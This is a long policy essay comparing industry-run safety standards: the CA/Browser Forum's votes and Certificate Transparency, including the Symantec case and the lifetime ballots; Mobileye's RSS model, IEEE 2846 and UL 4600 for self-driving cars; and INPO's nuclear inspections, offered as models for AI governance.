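TLS encryption doesn't help someone who has connected to an impostor, so a website must also present a certificate. It gets one from a certificate authority, an organisation that checks whether the applicant controls a domain name, such as example.com, and then signs a statement tying that name to the applicant's encryption key. Most authorities sell certificates, but Let's Encrypt, one of the most popular, gives them away.

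With few exceptions, any certificate authority that a browser maker has approved can vouch for any website, so a careless one endangers even sites that have never been its customers. In a March 2017 post to Chrome's developers, Google listed an approved authority's main duties as checking that applicants control their domains, searching its own records for unauthorised certificates, and protecting its systems against fraud.

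### Who votes on the rules

The CA/Browser Forum is a voluntary group in which certificate authorities and browser makers write common rules, called the Baseline Requirements. Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Bylaws*, a ballot passes only if it meets four conditions:

- At least two-thirds of the authorities' votes are in favour.
- At least "fifty percent (50%) plus one" of the browser makers' votes are in favour.
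- At least one member of each group votes in favour.
- More than half of the active members take part.

Abstentions count towards the last condition but not the first two. Either the certificate authorities or the browser makers can block a rule. If 30 authorities vote, 11 of them can stop a proposal by voting against it, even if every browser maker wants it.

Website owners and browser users have no vote in the Forum. They can read its public mailing list, and outsiders who sign its patent agreement can join working groups and post. The Baseline Requirements therefore fall short of a multi-stakeholder standard. They are closest to an association standard, but an unusual one, because the certificate authorities that must follow the rules share the vote with the browser makers that decide whether their certificates work.

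The Forum says it has no regulatory power over its members. Its rules matter because browser makers require certificate authorities to follow them, and a browser maker can add stricter rules without anyone's approval.

### How the public logs work

Domain owners once had no reliable way to learn that a certificate authority had issued a certificate for their name. Google's engineers designed Certificate Transparency to make certificates public. Laurie and colleagues published the design through the IETF in June 2013 as RFC 6962, *Certificate Transparency*, an experimental document rather than an endorsed standard.

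The system works as follows:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a near-identical version, called a pre-certificate, to one or more public logs.
2. The log returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to adding the entry within a fixed time.
3. The authority supplies the timestamp with the finished certificate. A browser can refuse any certificate that lacks one.
4. The log adds the entry to a hash tree and regularly publishes a signed summary of the whole tree.
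5. Anyone can download the entries and look for certificates that shouldn't exist. Anyone can also check that the log has kept every entry it accepted.

A hash is a short string, in this case 32 bytes long, calculated from a piece of data. Changing the data changes the hash, and in practice nobody can find two different pieces of data with the same hash. To build a hash tree, the log hashes each certificate, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. The root depends on every entry in the log.

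If a log holds four certificates, A, B, C and D, it can prove that C is among them by supplying only two hashes, the hash of D and the joint hash of A and B. The person checking hashes C, combines the result with the hash of D, and combines that with the joint hash of A and B. If the final hash matches the signed root, C is in the log. *Certificate Transparency*, an earlier draft (Laurie, 2012), calls the list of supplied hashes an audit path.

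Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log that has doubled 30 times from a single entry has about 1.07 billion entries, and its proof needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. Downloading the hashes of all the entries would take about 34 gigabytes.

A similar proof shows that a log only adds entries. If the log grows from four certificates to eight, the old root becomes the hash of one half of the new tree. The log supplies the hash of the other half, and the checker combines the two to get the new root. If the operator had removed certificate A, the result would not match the new root. An operator could still show different trees to different people, so checkers also need to compare the signed roots they have received.

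The logs don't block anything, and they don't show whether a domain's owner asked for a certificate, so someone has to check them. They also don't help with certificates that nobody logs, which is why the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) states the aim that browsers will eventually refuse unlogged certificates.

### Symantec's missing certificates

On 1 January 2015, Chrome began requiring certificates to be recorded in public logs, at first only Extended Validation (EV) certificates, which involve closer checks on the owner's identity. On 14 September, Thawte, a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec, issued an EV pre-certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. Google found it in the logs and announced the discovery four days later, as Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) recount in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*. Symantec had created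 the pre-certificate during internal testing.

Symantec first mentioned "a small number" of certificates for three domains and dismissed several employees, according to iTnews' *Symantec fires staffers after release of bogus Google certs*. On 2 October it reported the results of an "exhaustive review" of more than 100,000 test certificates going back to 1995. Symantec's *Test Certificates Incident Final Report* (2015) put the total at 23 certificates: six for Google, seven for the browser maker Opera and ten for three unnamed organisations.

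That total was far too low. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google found several more questionable certificates using only the logs "and a few minutes of work". Symantec reopened its investigation and on 12 October added 164 certificates for 76 domain owners. It also found about 2,500 for unregistered domains. (Symantec gives 2,548 and Google 2,458, so one of them probably swapped two digits.) The Baseline Requirements had permitted certificates for unregistered domains until April 2014, and Symantec admitted that it had not updated its testing policy.

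Symantec maintained that the certificates had never left its test labs and that it had destroyed their keys. Google had said in September that it had no reason to think users were at risk. The worry was that a certificate authority had audited itself after a public warning and still missed most of the problem. Symantec conceded that logs, combined with monitoring by domain owners, could be an effective way to find such mistakes. Google then required Symantec to log every new certificate from 1 June 2016 and to undergo an outside security audit.

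Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, made the second discovery. On 19 January 2017 he published a list of about 270 suspicious certificates that he had found in the logs. They came from several authorities and contained words such as "test" or "example". According to Symantec's account in *Issue T*, 127 of them came from its own authorities, and a partner company, CrossCert, had issued all 127.

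By late March Google had raised the number from 127 certificates to at least 30,000, mainly by questioning Symantec. Google learned that at least four outside companies could issue certificates through Symantec's systems and that Symantec had not supervised them properly. CircleID's *Google to Distrust Symantec-Issued Certificates Amid Misuse* (2017) quotes Symantec calling Google's statements "exaggerated and misleading" and complaining that Google had singled it out.

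Symantec had reason to dispute the figure of 30,000 certificates. Mozilla counted more than 10,000 from CrossCert and more than 20,000 from other partners, so the figure seems to cover everything the partners issued, including certificates with nothing wrong in them. But a browser maker has little basis for telling good certificates from bad ones when an authority can't show that anyone did the checks properly.

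Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) gives the timetable Google settled on in July 2017. Chrome 66, due in April 2018, would reject Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, when Symantec had to start logging all its certificates. Chrome 70, due that October, would reject nearly all remaining certificates from Symantec's old systems. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, instead of rebuilding it. At Mozilla, Gervase Markham (2017) proposed accepting Google's date by default, because acting earlier would have meant Firefox breaking websites before Chrome did.

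### What the logs did and what Chrome did

The logs made the discoveries possible. Google learned of the google.com pre-certificate within days, and Ayer could search certificates from many authorities without asking any of them for access. But a log entry looks the same whether or not anyone checked the applicant, so no one could tell from the logs alone that Symantec had failed to supervise its partners.

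The penalty depended on Chrome's power to refuse certificates. The Baseline Requirements already prohibited what Symantec had done, but the Forum could not punish it. Chrome was by some counts the most widely used browser, and few websites could get by with a certificate that it rejected. Even the first discovery depended on this power, because Google had made logging a condition for EV certificates nine months earlier.

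Google's power to refuse certificates had limits. Symantec had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates in January 2015, so refusing them overnight would have broken a large part of the web. Google also noted that when only one browser refuses an authority, users often blame the browser. It therefore phased out Symantec's certificates, and Chrome kept accepting some of them for 21 months after Ayer's report.

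### The dispute over certificate lifetimes

A certificate records facts that were true on the day it was issued. The domain may have changed hands since then, or someone may have stolen the key. The authority can revoke the certificate before it expires, but a browser may have to contact another server to find out, and that server may be slow or unavailable. An expiry date is more reliable because the browser can read it from the certificate itself.

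A mistake in checking an applicant can affect users for up to the time an authority may reuse the check plus the maximum lifetime of a certificate. In 2019 each limit was 825 days, so a mistake could affect users for 1,650 days, or about four and a half years. Limits of 398 days each would cut this to 796. The rules planned for 2029 allow 10 days for reusing a domain check and 47 for the certificate, a total of 57 days.

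The Forum took eight years to reach those rules. The vote columns give yes, no and abstentions.

| Vote | Maximum lifetime proposed | Authorities | Browser makers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | 398 days, down from 39 months | 1–24–3 | 2–2–1 | Failed |
| March 2017 | 825 days, down from 39 months | No votes against | 5–0–1 | Passed |
| September 2019 | 398 days, down from 825 | 11–20–2 | 7–0–0 | Failed |
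| July 2020 | 398 days, among other changes | 15–4–1 | 5–0–1 | Passed |
| April 2025 | 47 days by 2029, down from 398 | 25–0–5 | 4–0–0 | Passed |

Google first tried to limit certificate lifetimes to 398 days with the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 185* (2017). Let's Encrypt was the only certificate authority to support it, and the browser makers were split, with Microsoft and the Chinese company Qihoo 360 against it. DigiCert's representative, Ben Wilson (2017), wrote in *Ballot 185 (Revised)* that its customers "just aren't ready". Comodo's representative, Alden (2017), suspected in *Ballot 185 (Revised)* that Google would impose the limit whatever the result. A month later, members agreed on 825 days instead, a compromise that Helme, in *Ballot SC22*, says passed without issue.

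Google tried again in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019), with endorsements from Apple and Let's Encrypt. Every browser maker voted for it, but only 35% of the authorities' votes were in favour, about half the share it needed. In *Ballot SC22*, Entrust's representative, Bailey (2019), objected that the sponsors had provided no comprehensive security analysis. He also cited a DigiCert survey in which 81% of responding customers opposed the change and 70% used no automation to replace certificates.

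The survey is good evidence that the change would be inconvenient, but it can't show whether the change would make the web safer. *Ballot SC22* (Sleevi, 2019) quotes a message from another participant, who took such answers as a sign of how badly many large organisations managed their certificates.

Apple then acted alone. Apple's Clint Wilson (2020) announced on Mozilla's mailing list that the company would require certificates issued from 1 September 2020 to last no more than 398 days. The limit applied to authorities on Apple's built-in list, not to those that companies or users added to their own devices. An authority could still sell a two-year certificate, but Apple's phones and computers would reject it.

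In July, before Apple's limit took effect, the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC31* (2020) brought the common rules into line with the browser makers' own. Sleevi (2020) explained in *VOTING BEGINS* that browser makers had added requirements that auditors didn't routinely check. Seven certificate authorities that had voted against a 398-day limit ten months earlier, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, now voted yes. The ballot contained other changes, so the two votes aren't perfectly comparable. But the seven probably switched because Apple had already decided the matter, and voting no could no longer preserve longer-lived certificates for the public web.

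Cisco, which belonged to the browser makers' voting group, abstained. In *VOTING BEGINS*, its representative, Purvis (2020), supported the shorter lifetime but worried about the precedent of adopting something the Forum had rejected. If one browser maker can reverse a vote by acting alone, the certificate authorities have less reason to negotiate.

Apple's move resembles the mixed system in Farrell and Saloner's model. Either side can act alone in the model, but only the browser makers could do so with web certificates, so the Forum's rule converged on theirs.

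The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) passed with no votes against. Apple proposed it, and Google, Mozilla and the certificate authority Sectigo endorsed it. According to Encryption Consulting, it limits certificates to 200 days from 15 March 2026, 100 days from 15 March 2027 and 47 days from 15 March 2029. The first limit is already in force, and the certificate authority SSL.com now issues certificates for 198 days, according to its page *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*. The gradual schedule and better tools for automatic renewal probably won some votes. Some authorities may also have expected the browser makers to impose a limit anyway, but we can't tell these motives apart from the vote alone.

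### Costs for people without a vote

Browser makers can tighten the rules while other people do most of the extra work. An organisation with 500 certificates that renews each one as late as the rules permit would make about 460 renewals a year under a 398-day limit and nearly 3,900 under a 47-day limit. Without automation, that could keep several people busy full-time.

Some website owners made this objection when Google invited comments on its plan for Symantec. One accused Google of harming "30,000+ innocent bystanders" and said his own sites had suffered when Google stopped trusting StartCom, a much cheaper authority. He had no vote at Google, and neither he nor Symantec could appeal to a neutral body. Google at least discussed its plan in public, and said in the same post that Microsoft and Apple did not announce such changes before making them.

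Google also had interests of its own. Another commenter pointed out that many of Google's certificates depended on an authority belonging to Symantec. In the final plan, Google exempted a few independently run and audited authorities under Symantec's, and its own appears to have been one of them. The exemption had a sound security reason, but Google seems to have benefited from it.

The browser makers mainly reply that they protect users, who also have no vote and can't judge certificates themselves. The sponsors of the 2019 ballot argued that authorities were shifting the burden of their practices onto users and browsers, and that shorter lifetimes would reduce it. If browser makers could act only through the Forum, a minority of certificate sellers could block any limit on the certificates they sell. Website owners can also avoid much of the work by automating renewal. Six Colors (2020),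 a site about Apple, noted that Let's Encrypt already issued free 90-day certificates that renewed automatically. A browser that rejects too many working websites also risks losing users.

This reply is convincing for Symantec. Google published its reasons and, after public discussion, replaced a series of shrinking age limits, which one developer had called confusing, with two main cut-off dates. The reply is less convincing for certificate lifetimes. The sponsors listed plausible benefits in both 2019 and 2025, and in 2025 they cited research on out-of-date certificates, but they did not estimate in either ballot how much harm a particular limit would prevent or weigh it against the burden of renewals. Browser makers also bear little of that burden, so their strictness towards certificate authorities is weak evidence that they would be equally strict about a rule for their own products.

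## Self-driving cars: Mobileye's safety model and the IEEE standard

In 2017 Mobileye, an Intel subsidiary that develops self-driving technology, proposed a safety rule called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) for its own cars and other companies' cars. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the fact that no car can avoid every accident. On a busy motorway, other drivers can hit a car from any side, and it may have nowhere to go. RSS therefore aims only for a self-driving car never to cause an accident. A car that follows the rules isn't at fault, even if it ends up in a crash.

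Mobileye's safety model has five basic rules. A car must not hit the car ahead, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where visibility is poor and avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. Mobileye's researchers present these rules as an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others.

Mobileye's researchers wanted a mathematical model because test driving provides too little evidence. They estimated that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and argued that the public would expect self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Checking this would take at least a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. Even then, a car that causes one fatal accident per billion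 hours has about a 37% chance of completing the test without one, so the test couldn't reliably distinguish it from a car that never causes any.

### The following distance

The main rule sets a minimum distance between a car and the one in front. It assumes that the front car suddenly brakes hard, and that the rear car is accelerating at that moment and takes a little time to react. The minimum distance is the greater of zero and the result of this calculation:

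d_min = max{0, v_r ρ + a ρ²/2 + (v_r + a ρ)²/(2 b_min) − v_f²/(2 b_max)}

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ (rho) is the response time, or how long the rear car takes to start braking.
- a is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least braking the rear car will then apply.
- b_max is the hardest the front car might brake.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 second, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres before it brakes. By then it is going at 22 m/s and needs another 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop. The front car needs 20²/16 = 25 metres. The minimum distance is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

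Changing one assumption at a time changes the answer a good deal:

| Assumption changed | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more, instead of 4 | 36.3 m |
| The rear car responds in half a second, instead of one | 40.4 m |
| The front car may brake at 10 m/s², instead of 8 | 61.5 m |
| The front car may stop instantly | 81.5 m |

The common two-second rule would give 40 metres. That is too close under the original assumptions but more than enough if the rear car can brake at 6 m/s².

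When the distance falls below the minimum, RSS classifies the situation as dangerous and prescribes a response. The rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b_min* or harder until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this works is that two cars can't collide without first being too close, and a rear car that responds correctly as soon as they are too close will stop in time. The same argument applies each time the situation recurs, so the rear car never hits the front one.

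*Algorithmic Ethics*, a paper on the obligations of self-driving cars, later objected that Mobileye had not written its rules in formal logic, so no one could derive their consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) answered part of this objection for Mobileye's rule for following another car. It describes a formal version of the rule and a proof, made with the theorem-proving program KeYmaera X, that cars obeying it do not collide.

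Both proofs still depend on the assumed numbers. If the front car brakes harder than b_max, there may be a crash even though the rear car did everything right. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that regulators should choose reasonable values, because a b_max high enough to cover nearly every case would make the car so cautious that it would hold up traffic. Leaving the choice to regulators seems right, because a developer choosing its own values has a commercial reason to prefer short distances. Passengers dislike an overly cautious car, and other drivers cut in front of it.

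The proofs also assume that the car knows where everything is. For sensing, Mobileye relied on statistics rather than proof, using at least two independent subsystems to detect each object. If their failures are independent, two subsystems that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Fog that affects both could make joint failures far more common.

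### Ice, hills and better brakes

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined how the formula would work on real roads. The research wasn't fully independent of Mobileye, because Intel funded it and employed Jack Weast. Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk worked at Edge Case Research, a safety company. The Intel connection also makes it hard to dismiss the paper's criticisms as a competitor's.

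Mobileye's formula for safe following distance misses a type of crash. It compares where the two cars come to rest, which works when the front car brakes harder. If the rear car has better brakes, it can hit the front car while both are still moving, even though its calculated stopping point is safely behind the front car's.

For example, if the braking figures in the earlier calculation are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4, the formula gives a minimum distance of 1.25 metres. But during the one-second response time, the rear car speeds up to 22 m/s while the front car slows to 16, and the gap shrinks by 3 metres. It shrinks by another 4.5 metres before the rear car, braking harder, slows to the front car's speed. The rear car therefore needs 7.5 metres, six times what the formula gives. Mobileye's proof is still valid, because it assumes that the front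 car brakes harder, but anyone who used the formula without noticing that assumption could have built an unsafe car. Koopman and colleagues proposed an extra calculation for these cases.

The braking figures are hard to know. A car can't brake harder than the grip of its tyres allows, and grip depends on the tyres and the road surface. Downhill, the car presses less firmly on the road while gravity pulls it forward. If the coefficient of friction is 0.5, a car can brake at about 4.9 m/s² on level ground but only 3.9 m/s² on a 10% descent. In a bend, the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car, leaving less for braking. Two cars on the same snowy road may also have very different grip if one is in cleared tyre tracks and the other is slightly to the side, on ice.

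Koopman and colleagues calculated the minimum following distance for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). It is 40.5 metres if the rear car can brake at 0.6g or more (g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s²) and the front car at no more than 1g. It rises to 727 metres if the rear car is on ice and may manage only 0.05g, and there is no limit on how hard the front car can brake, so a car that always allowed for the worst case would be unusable.

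Koopman and colleagues suggested dividing driving conditions into many narrow categories, such as flat, dry motorway or icy hill, and proving the car safe within each. The car would switch between categories as conditions changed. The proof would hold as long as the car had chosen the right category, but that choice can never be certain, because any series of sensor readings might be wrong. They admit that this may look like moving the uncertainty around. It does move the uncertainty to the choice of category, but engineers can test that choice because each category has definite limits.

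### How the IEEE left out the formula

In December 2019 the IEEE agreed to develop a standard for how self-driving cars make decisions. Weast was to lead the work, with RSS as a starting point. According to Intel's *IEEE to Define a Formal Model for Safe Automated Vehicle Decision-Making* (2019), the standard would include a mathematical model, a method for testing cars against it and the tools to do so, and the IEEE expected to publish it within a year.

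The working group first met on 30 January 2020 at an Intel site in San Jose. Intel presented RSS, and Nvidia presented its own model, Safety Force Field. Both companies had patents or patent applications covering their models. The minutes from IEEE (2020) record a proposal, which the group followed, to seek agreement on assumptions outside any particular model, since nearly all models need them.

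The minutes don't show whether the rivalry between Intel and Nvidia was the reason. But each company had its own patented design, much like two firms that each insist on their own connector, and this solution meant neither had to adopt the other's design.

IEEE (2022) published the finished standard, IEEE 2846, on 22 April 2022. It doesn't prescribe a model. For each of a set of common driving situations, it lists the assumptions about other road users that a developer must consider. An overview of the draft from IEEE (2022) gives these examples:

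| Driving situation | What the developer must make an assumption about |
|---|---|
| Following another road user | The hardest they might brake |
| Driving alongside someone | How fast they might move sideways, and how slowly they might react |
| Driving between two road users | How hard the one behind might accelerate, and how weakly they might brake |
| A pedestrian or cyclist crossing | How fast they might move, and how sharply they might turn |
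| Overtaking towards oncoming traffic | How hard the oncoming driver might accelerate, and how weakly they might brake |
| A junction with a blocked view | How a hidden road user might accelerate, brake and turn |

The first row corresponds to b_max in the RSS formula. The standard requires the developer to have a b_max but does not specify its value.

The working group had around 30 member organisations, with one vote each, according to Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*. They included chipmakers such as Nvidia, Qualcomm and Arm, the carmaker Ford, and the self-driving companies Waymo and Zoox. National Taiwan University committed to taking part at the first meeting, and the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology had joined by the end of 2020, as IEEE (2021) reported. So a few members from outside the industry had a vote, but most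 of the members named in these documents were companies, and none represented pedestrians or cyclists, whose behaviour the standard makes assumptions about. Intel's influence over the group later declined. Weast stepped down as chair in 2022, and by 2023 the three officers came from Uber, Waymo and Zoox, according to IEEE (2023).

In an IEEE SA interview, *Driving Responsible Advancement of Automated Vehicles*, Weast explained why the standard leaves out the values. He compared them to speed limits, which governments set according to how much risk a society accepts. At the time, the working group knew of only two comparable assumptions in regulation. A United Nations rule on automated lane-keeping treats braking at more than 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. Germany lets developers assume that the vehicle ahead will brake at no more than 10 m/s².

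The evidence doesn't settle the values either. The group reviewed 30 technical documents on how road users move. For pedestrians, it found average speeds of about 1.5 to 1.9 m/s at crossings, and maximums of 4.6 m/s in one study of people crossing illegally and 12.4 m/s in other sources, about the top speed of the best sprinters. Someone standing 3 metres from a car's path would reach it in 2 seconds at 1.5 m/s, 0.65 seconds at 4.6 m/s and 0.24 seconds at 12.4 m/s. A car that allowed for 12.4 m/s would have to drive very slowly past every pedestrian, and no study can determine how small a chance of hitting a runner is small enough.

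So the companies had a good argument for leaving the values to governments. A developer who follows the list of assumptions also has to consider that a driver might pull out from behind a parked lorry, and a regulator can see which quantities need a limit. Competing models can use the same assumptions, which makes them easier to compare.

But the group avoided almost every decision that would have restricted its members. Two developers could both follow the standard while the first assumes that the car ahead will brake at up to 6 m/s² and the second assumes 10. In the first RSS example, the first developer's car would keep 48 metres back and the second's 61.5. The standard lacks the promised test tools and sets no pass/fail criteria. It also excludes errors in perception and prediction, and IEEE's *WG*, the working group's web page, warns that the standard doesn't guarantee the safety of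 the whole system.

The January 2022 overview nevertheless claimed that only IEEE 2846 provides a framework for acceptable risk. That overstates what the standard does, because it doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Speed limits work because a government has chosen a number and the police can measure whether a driver exceeds it. Until a regulator does the same for b_max, developers choose their own values, as AI companies later did with the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks.

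RSS and IEEE 2846 therefore converged on which assumptions matter, but only RSS prescribes what a car has to do. Since the standard prescribes no distance formula, it also doesn't require the correction that Koopman and colleagues proposed.

### UL 4600 and the safety case

UL 4600, first published in April 2020 by the US standards body Underwriters Laboratories, instead requires the developer to write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The standard covers the whole vehicle, including sensing and machine learning, which IEEE 2846 leaves out. To justify a following distance, for example, a developer would have to explain why its braking figures were reasonable and what evidence supported them.

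The first edition had 281 pages, most of them lists of things to consider. Each clause sets a requirement, followed by prompts that range from mandatory to recommended. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* mentions lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads on fresh black tarmac. Koopman, the lead technical contributor, says developers can skip items that don't apply to their vehicle, and that the lists are there to stop them missing any that do.

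A panel of 31 experts voted on the text of UL 4600 after receiving hundreds of comments. Its members came from Intel, Uber, Nissan and the self-driving companies Argo AI and Aurora, but also from the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, the insurer Liberty Mutual, the US Department of Transportation and several universities. UL 4600 is therefore more clearly a multi-stakeholder standard than IEEE 2846. People outside the panel can take part in revisions but can't vote.

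The work grew out of an event in April 2018, a month after an Uber prototype killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in the first recorded traffic death involving a self-driving vehicle. Uber's head of safety was among the first to join the panel, and the company had material to contribute because it had already been developing its own approach for some time. In July 2019, while the panel was still at work, Uber put its safety case framework in the public domain, so the company's standard and the panel's developed side by side.

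Like the IEEE's working group, UL's panel left open the hardest decision, which is how much risk to accept. UL's *Intent and key principles* states that UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. A developer could therefore write a thorough safety case for a car that many people would consider too dangerous. But the developer would have to write down its reasons, and an assessor could find any gaps in them.

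The value of this depends on the assessor, who may work for the developer. Koopman encourages companies to use an outside firm, but the standard doesn't require it. His unofficial guide, *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, explains that the assessor mainly checks whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The development team's own experts judge its technical substance. Anyone who registers can read UL 4600 online for free, but the company doesn't have to publish its safety case or even announce that it complies. An outsider might have noticed the flaw in the RSS formula by reading Mobileye's published paper, but couldn't have found it in a private safety case.

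Critics have mostly made other complaints. Some developers protested that such a thick document would create too much work. Others asked whether it was too early for a standard because it might lock in outdated technology. Koopman's reply to the second objection is convincing, since UL 4600 doesn't require any particular sensor or design and the panel can revise it at any time. The first objection is harder to dismiss, because a developer still has to read hundreds of prompts and decide which ones matter. But that is a modest amount of work for a company that wants to put driverless cars on public roads.

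### Current editions and regulators

Underwriters Laboratories expected to update UL 4600 about once a year. The second edition appeared in March 2022 and the third in March 2023. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced that the standard now covered driverless trucks. The American National Standards Institute's catalogue, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), lists the third edition as the most recent. IEEE 2846 is still in its 2022 edition, with an amendment, 2846a-2025. Its working group has also written IEEE 3321-2024, a guide for developers on how to find values for the assumptions. Like the main standard, the guide doesn't guarantee that the result is safe.

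Both standards are voluntary in the United States. UL Standards & Engagement's *autonomous vehicles* page says no mandatory federal rules apply specifically to self-driving vehicles, although some states have their own requirements. In testimony to Congress, Koopman (2023) argued that the government should require companies to follow their own industry's safety standards, as the Department of Transportation had proposed in late 2020. He said companies had strong incentives to cut corners.

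Some companies use UL 4600 voluntarily. The trucking company Gatik calls it the ideal foundation for its own safety case framework, according to UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes the standard. The publisher chose this example, so it doesn't show how common voluntary use is.

Weast's group presented IEEE 2846 to US, Chinese and United Nations officials and expected regulators to supply the numbers. The group's web page lists the amendment and the guidance for developers but names no regulator that has supplied them.

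## Nuclear power, offshore drilling and chemicals: standards run by industry associations

The groups that wrote IEEE 2846 and UL 4600 gave at least a few outsiders a vote, but companies in other dangerous industries have set safety rules through associations they run themselves, as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to do for AI. US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. US chemical companies adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The oil industry's association, the American Petroleum Institute (API), had been writing safety standards for decades when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010.

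### Shared reputation

Companies join these bodies partly because one company's accident hurts the others. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) describes polls by the chemical company Dow Canada in the early 1980s, which found that people within six kilometres of its plants had specific opinions about Dow. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that in US polls, people who lived more than a few miles from a plant didn't distinguish between chemical companies. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and a careful company could do little about this alone. After the Deepwater Horizon accident, the US government stopped all deepwater drilling, including on rigs that had nothing to do with the accident.

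*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) points out that a shared reputation also tempts companies to free-ride. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can save 2 by cutting back on maintenance, and that this adds 10 to the damage the industry should expect from accidents. If 20 companies share the damage equally, the one that cuts back loses only 0.5 and comes out 1.5 ahead, while the industry as a whole loses 8. Reputation alone would deter the company only if fewer than five companies shared the damage, because its own share would then exceed the 2 it saves. Larger industries need some way to catch and penalise members that neglect safety.

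### Inspections and grades at INPO

INPO's directors are 12 chief executives and 2 presidents of its member companies, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. Nobody from outside the industry sits on the board, so INPO is an industry association in the strict sense.

The fullest public account of how INPO works is *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the Oil Spill Commission, which President Obama appointed to investigate Deepwater Horizon. The commission studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. The chapter describes how teams of about 20 people inspect every nuclear site every two years. A third of the team are permanent inspectors, another third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies' plants for that inspection only.

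An inspection takes five or six weeks: two studying data from the plant, two on site, one writing the report and possibly another going over the results with INPO's president. Inspectors watch operators handle simulated emergencies and, where they can, observe the reactor starting up or shutting down. They also examine how the staff learn from their own mistakes. INPO avoids checklists because it thinks they would encourage plants to tick boxes. Between visits, it monitors data from each plant, such as equipment performance and power output. INPO's Jeff Place explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) that a site with three reactors can compare them with one another, and its head office can compare them with the rest of the industry.

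Each site then receives a grade from 1, the best, to 5. The commission gave the distribution around 2010, when the United States had 66 nuclear sites:

| Grade | Share of sites | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 40% | Congratulations at an industry dinner |
| 2 | 40–50% | No special announcement |
| 3 or 4 | 10–15% | For a 4, the chief executive must explain the problems to the other chief executives |
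| 5 | None since the late 1980s | The plant shuts down |

INPO's president reads out the grades once a year at a private meeting for chief executives only. Attendance is compulsory, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). In the same article, the chairman of American Electric Power said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors but knew less about two of its coal-fired units. The meeting makes a maintenance problem at one plant personally embarrassing for the chief executive, who has the power to fix it.

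INPO can also hire good inspectors because it matches industry salaries. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, or a little under $1 million for each of the country's 104 reactors. Place told Camacho (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026) that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. By that figure, preventing one shutdown would cover a reactor's share of the budget for about ten years at the 2010 level. Some of INPO's work may therefore pay for itself, which gives its members a reason to cooperate even when they aren't worried about an accident.

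### The insurer and the regulator behind INPO

Plant owners insure their property through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the industry owns jointly. The insurer can look at INPO's grades but gets no copies, and it charges less to insure sites with better grades. An owner that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally strict oversight from somewhere else. None had tried by 2011, and the commission thought the insurer's board would quickly discuss cancelling the cover of any owner that did.

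The NRC can order a plant to shut down. INPO's staff meet with the NRC four times a year to discuss general trends, and INPO tells the NRC about any plant with serious problems. The two organisations also jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), the official account of US nuclear safety for other countries.

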